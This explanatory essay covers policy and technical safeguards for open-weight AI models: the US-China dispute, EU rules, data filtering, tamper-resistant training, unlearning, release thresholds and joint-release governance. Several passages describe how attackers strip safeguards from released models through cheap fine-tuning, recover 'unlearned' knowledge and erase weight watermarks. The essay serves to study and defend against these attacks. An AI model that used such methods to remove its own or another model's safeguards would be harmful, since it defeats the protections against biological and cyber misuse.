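Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied in a post on Anthropic's website on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight AI.

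He argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models would be a poor remedy for both of his fears. The main one is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America has and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government can do that with a secret model, so it makes no difference whether Airbnb uses Qwen. His other fear is that people will use AI for cyber or biological attacks, and he accepts that open models may be riskier here. But a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies, which are unlikely to be the attackers.

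Amodei asks for three other measures:

- **Chip controls.** America should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese laboratories build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Amodei thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.
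- **Mandatory testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Chip controls and action against distillation would also help Anthropic by slowing its cheapest competitors. Amodei admits that a ban would have protected American AI companies, but says that was never his goal.

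Both sides reject a blanket ban, say open models widen access and give customers more control, and want targeted action against improper copying. They would probably disagree about where improper copying begins, because a customer who collects a million answers from a model to train a small support chatbot is doing much the same thing as a laboratory that collects them to build a rival.

The letter and Amodei also disagree about what evidence should justify safeguards. The letter argues that open models help defenders, and it calls for protections that address "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei thinks open models may help attackers more, especially in biology, and wants developers to test for this before release. His position makes more sense because nobody can reverse an open release.

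Amodei doesn't say who would set the pass mark for the tests he proposes, or what would happen to an open model that failed. If the government could forbid its release, the rule would amount to a ban on the most dangerous open models. American law also can't make Moonshot submit a model for testing. Congress could forbid American companies to use untested models, but by Amodei's own argument that wouldn't stop attackers. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global and include China, and he thinks limited cooperation may be possible because China doesn't want AI-made biological weapons either.

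### What the government did

After the industry's protest, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. In early August it settled on a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The review therefore covers only models that developers can still withdraw after releasing them. A lobbyist told Axios that a system based on voluntary cooperation "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

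The government then acted against Chinese developers by other means. In October it told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and services, and it imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing from advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Five days later the Commerce Department blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six other Asian companies because it suspected them of diverting chips to China, not because of open weights (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

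Much of Amodei's first two measures therefore became policy, and they may affect open models more than a ban on their use would have. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because closed developers have become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

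These forecasts come from people with an interest in the outcome, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week. But if the forecasts are right, the lag between closed and open models will grow. That would give defenders more time to repair flaws. It would also mean that countries such as Senegal and Jamaica, which had no part in the quarrel, wait longer for free models, because their reliance on Chinese developers makes them partly dependent on American chip policy.

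Private companies could still use Chinese models in late November, but officials were looking for ways to discourage this. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan, still under discussion, to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI.

On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees went further, comparing Chinese models in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American telephone companies bought despite early warnings. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairs consider models harder to remove than the equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Their investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash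 and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of the chairs' twelve recommendations:

- build an American open-weight AI initiative;
- set a standard for where models come from, and create an "AI bill of materials" that lists a product's components;
- keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
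- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

The recommendation to build an American alternative is the most convincing, because companies chose Chinese models for their price and quality. It has support elsewhere in Congress, where a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A list of components would also be useful, since a hospital can't judge the risk of a component it doesn't know it is using.

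Keeping Chinese models out of American infrastructure addresses dependence and hidden faults, but not misuse. The chairs themselves cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October, which no American purchasing rule would have prevented. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

Such a rule could also affect Project Tapestry. If its partners started from Qwen, as they might, American members might not be allowed to use the resulting model in federal contract work, no matter how much they had changed it.

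### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt if they publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

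The licence has to be open, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require separate commercial agreements or restrict use above a certain number of users. DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify, but Kimi K3's probably would not, because it sets conditions for large companies.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attackers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, even if they plan to give the weights away.

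The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough measure of how dangerous it is. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, nearly four times the limit. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a much more capable model from 2026, used a little over half the limit. The Commission can designate a model below the limit, but someone must first notice that the model is dangerous. The great advantage of a computing limit is that developers know before they start training whether they will cross it.

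People who modify a model can also become responsible for it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this happens when a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a third of the original training compute as the usual threshold. A university that uses one percent of the original compute to add Swahili to a model falls well below that threshold, but so does a criminal who removes the model's safeguards, which takes even less compute.

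China encourages its companies to release open models. According to the House chairs, its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models also help Chinese manufacturing, because factories and logistics networks can use AI cheaply. Guidance from TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about risks, and specify prohibited uses. The guidance is meant for careful developers and doesn't stop criminals from ignoring the prohibitions.

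China's Ministry of Commerce called the October order to American agencies discriminatory and said it stretched the concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry also urged Washington to use the two countries' existing dialogue on AI, which would be an obvious place to discuss the global testing that Amodei wants. But China's support for openness may not last. The House chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

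### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can also change what a model learns, which none of these rules does. The most direct way is to delete dangerous text before pretraining begins. A program can search billions of documents for suspicious terms, and a small trained model can then classify the matches to determine which to remove. If a model was never trained on text about enhancing viruses, it has no hidden knowledge of the subject for an attacker to recover.

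In the best-known test of data filtering, from 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did not worsen the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The models also resisted learning the removed material when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of it.

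That is a much stronger result than any safeguard added after training has achieved, but the attack was cheap. By the usual rule, training such a model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 14 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, or $30 at the prices used earlier. An attacker would find it harder to collect that much relevant text, equivalent to tens of thousands of scientific papers. This would stop most amateurs, but perhaps not a state or a well-funded group.

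Results also vary with the method and subject. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI tried a version of it on gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works when developers remove whole fields of science or engineering, but works less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

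Hacking is an awkward case for filtering training data because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. A model trained without material on software flaws can't help anyone exploit or fix them. GLM-5.3's gains in hacking came from further training on an existing base model. Much of that training was presumably in ordinary programming, which a developer would probably not want to leave out.

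Filtering also has drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues' method removed many harmless documents, so honest users such as vaccine researchers would get a worse assistant. Developers may not notice that a filter misses too much until the end of an expensive training run. And a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example by connecting it to a library of virology papers.

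### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers who have already trained a model can try to make its safeguards harder to remove. One approach simulates the attacker during training. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, sees how dangerous the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack will work less well next time. In simplified form, training tries to minimise:

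L(θ) + λ × D(A(θ))

Here θ is the model's weights, L(θ) is its error on ordinary tasks, A(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and D measures how dangerous the attacked model is. The number λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance to attack. If λ is too low, the safeguards are easy to remove, and if it is too high, the model becomes less useful to everyone.

A related approach, called unlearning, is meant to remove knowledge of a subject from a trained model, but it tends to hide the knowledge instead. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers took models treated with leading unlearning methods and recovered the knowledge by training them on as few as ten unrelated examples.

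The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls this research promising but finds that robust results have so far been hard to achieve. One reason is that the method prepares the model only for attacks the developer thought to simulate. A published test may therefore overstate a safeguard's strength, since a real attacker can change the data, the step size or the length of training until the attack works. Casper and colleagues say that with enough data and fine-tuning, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to increase the amount of both that an attacker needs.

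The House chairs put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's model at a few thousand dollars. Raising that cost to several million would stop most criminals, but one rich group could still remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for the rest to use.

### Modules that a developer can leave out

Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data leaves every copy of a model without that knowledge, including the copies that vaccine researchers use. Separable modules might avoid this. During pretraining, the developer sets aside some of the model's weights for a dangerous subject, and training on text about that subject changes only those weights. The developer deletes them before release but keeps the complete model for approved laboratories.

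In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic tested a version of this idea on a model with about 250 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. After they removed the biology module, the model needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to relearn the subject as one treated with a standard unlearning method. Modules may also work better than filtering when labels are imperfect, because once part of a model specialises in a subject, that part also tends to learn from unlabelled text about it.

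Amodei pointed to newer research of this kind, by AE Studio and Anthropic, as a possible way to make open models safer. But Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far shown it only at small scale. In a large model, knowledge of virology may depend on so much ordinary biology and chemistry that it can't be cleanly separated. Like a filtered model, a model without the module could still use papers a user supplied. The developer would also have to guard the full version for as long as it was dangerous, since a thief would get everything the release left out.

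### Filters added by hosts

Companies that host open models for customers can use a separate model to check each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. They can also check who their customers are and limit how much they use the models.

Few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so a decent filter might stop a teenager who wants to use it for an attack. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers release such filters with their models to prevent accidental harm and give smaller companies a starting point.

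But anyone who has the weights can leave the filter out, so it does little against attackers who run the model privately. Filters also block some legitimate users, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July.

Sites that distribute models can remove versions stripped of their safeguards, but copies reappear under new names. Developers can hide a mark in the weights that identifies a copy's base model. An expert can often erase the mark, but it makes anonymous misuse somewhat harder and could help investigators after an attack.

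### Release thresholds

A developer still has to decide whether the safeguards for a particular model are good enough. The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, is the most detailed guide to this decision for open models. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, wrote it with Z.ai, one of the companies with the most to gain from releasing powerful open models.

The framework asks developers to judge four things together:

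- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who might misuse it, from ordinary users to groups with the resources of an AI company.
- **Enabling capability:** the most dangerous things a skilled group could get the model to do after retraining it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can prevent attacks and recover from them.

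A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. There is no formula for this, but under the framework an open model should cross at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with an attack, and that the help would let 10% of them succeed who would otherwise have failed. A closed service that stops 95% of these people from getting help would add 5 attacks a year, while an open model that stops none of them would add 100. To add only 5, the open model would have to be weak enough that its help let only 0.5% of them succeed.

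The result of this judgement puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even after malicious retraining | Publishes the weights, documents the model and watches for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable with safeguards | Releases in stages, or limits access to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release |

The framework's best idea is to judge a model by its most dangerous retrained version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Its advice on how much testing to do is less sound. Following the logic of marginal risk, it recommends the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for a model that exceeds the closed frontier, but only light measures for one well below it. If closed models become able to guide a novice to a pathogen and open models reach the same point a year later, the open models will be well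 below the frontier but just as dangerous as the closed ones were. The framework also tells developers to review the total effect of successive releases, which would catch this problem if they took it seriously.

The framework leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release increases that risk. This omission is surprising, because the critics' point that nobody can switch off every copy of a downloaded model doesn't depend on experimental evidence, and the framework also stresses that releases are irreversible.

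Societal resilience also varies by country. South Korea can spend far more on protecting its banks than Sierra Leone can, but an open model becomes available in both on the same day. A developer that judges resilience by conditions in Beijing or San Francisco will set the threshold too high for most of the world.

### Staged release

In the yellow zone, a developer widens access gradually. It might start with outside testers, then let security companies use the model, then sell access through its own service, and publish the weights last. It can still stop at any point before it publishes the weights.

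The framework's example is GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai held back for two weeks while security partners tested the model. The delay was better than releasing everything at once, but much shorter than the 60 days it took to write and install a fix in the earlier hospital example.

A delay is useful if defenders have time to act during it and if bad test results can stop the release. Z.ai had already announced the model, and a company in that position damages its reputation and loses customers if it withholds the weights. A developer could make the process more credible by publishing in advance which results would lead it to cancel the release. At present, each developer chooses its own testers, interprets the results and makes the final decision, and no outsider can block the release.

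### Who could stop the release of a joint model?

Unlike a single company, Tapestry's partners haven't settled who makes that decision, and their plans make some of the safeguards harder to use.

The partners will probably start from a model that another developer has already trained, so at first they can't use the strongest safeguard, which is filtering dangerous material out of the training text. When they train their own base model from scratch, each site will have to filter its own private documents. The other sites can't inspect those documents to check that the filtering worked, and a filter that works in English may miss the same material in Bengali. A research hospital might contribute dangerous virology papers without intending harm. The partners could all run one shared filter, tested in every language, but they would still need to examine the merged model for whatever got through.

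That examination requires the full weights, specialists in biology and hacking, and sensitive test questions. Few universities have all three. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI do this work, but countries that joined to escape foreign control may not want the British or American government to decide when they can publish. A panel drawn from several governments' institutes would be fairer but slower. It would also need to test in the members' languages, since safeguards can be weak in some of them, as Llama's were in Hindi.

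The partners can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to release it, so the rules should make it easier to hold a model back than to release it. For example, any three members could delay publication for six months, and publishing over the testers' objections could require a large majority. A government could abuse these rules to obstruct a release, claiming a security risk when it really objected to the model describing its political prisoners, so members asking for a delay should have to show their evidence to the testing panel.

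A formal right to refuse may not be enough, because distributed training of the kind Tapestry has tried puts a complete copy of the model at every site. If 20 sites each had a 2% chance per year of losing the weights to a thief or a disgruntled employee, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33% a year. If separable modules worked at full scale, most sites could hold only the part the consortium was willing to publish, while a few well-guarded sites trained and kept the rest. But those few sites would again control the most powerful version, and the other members would have to trust them.
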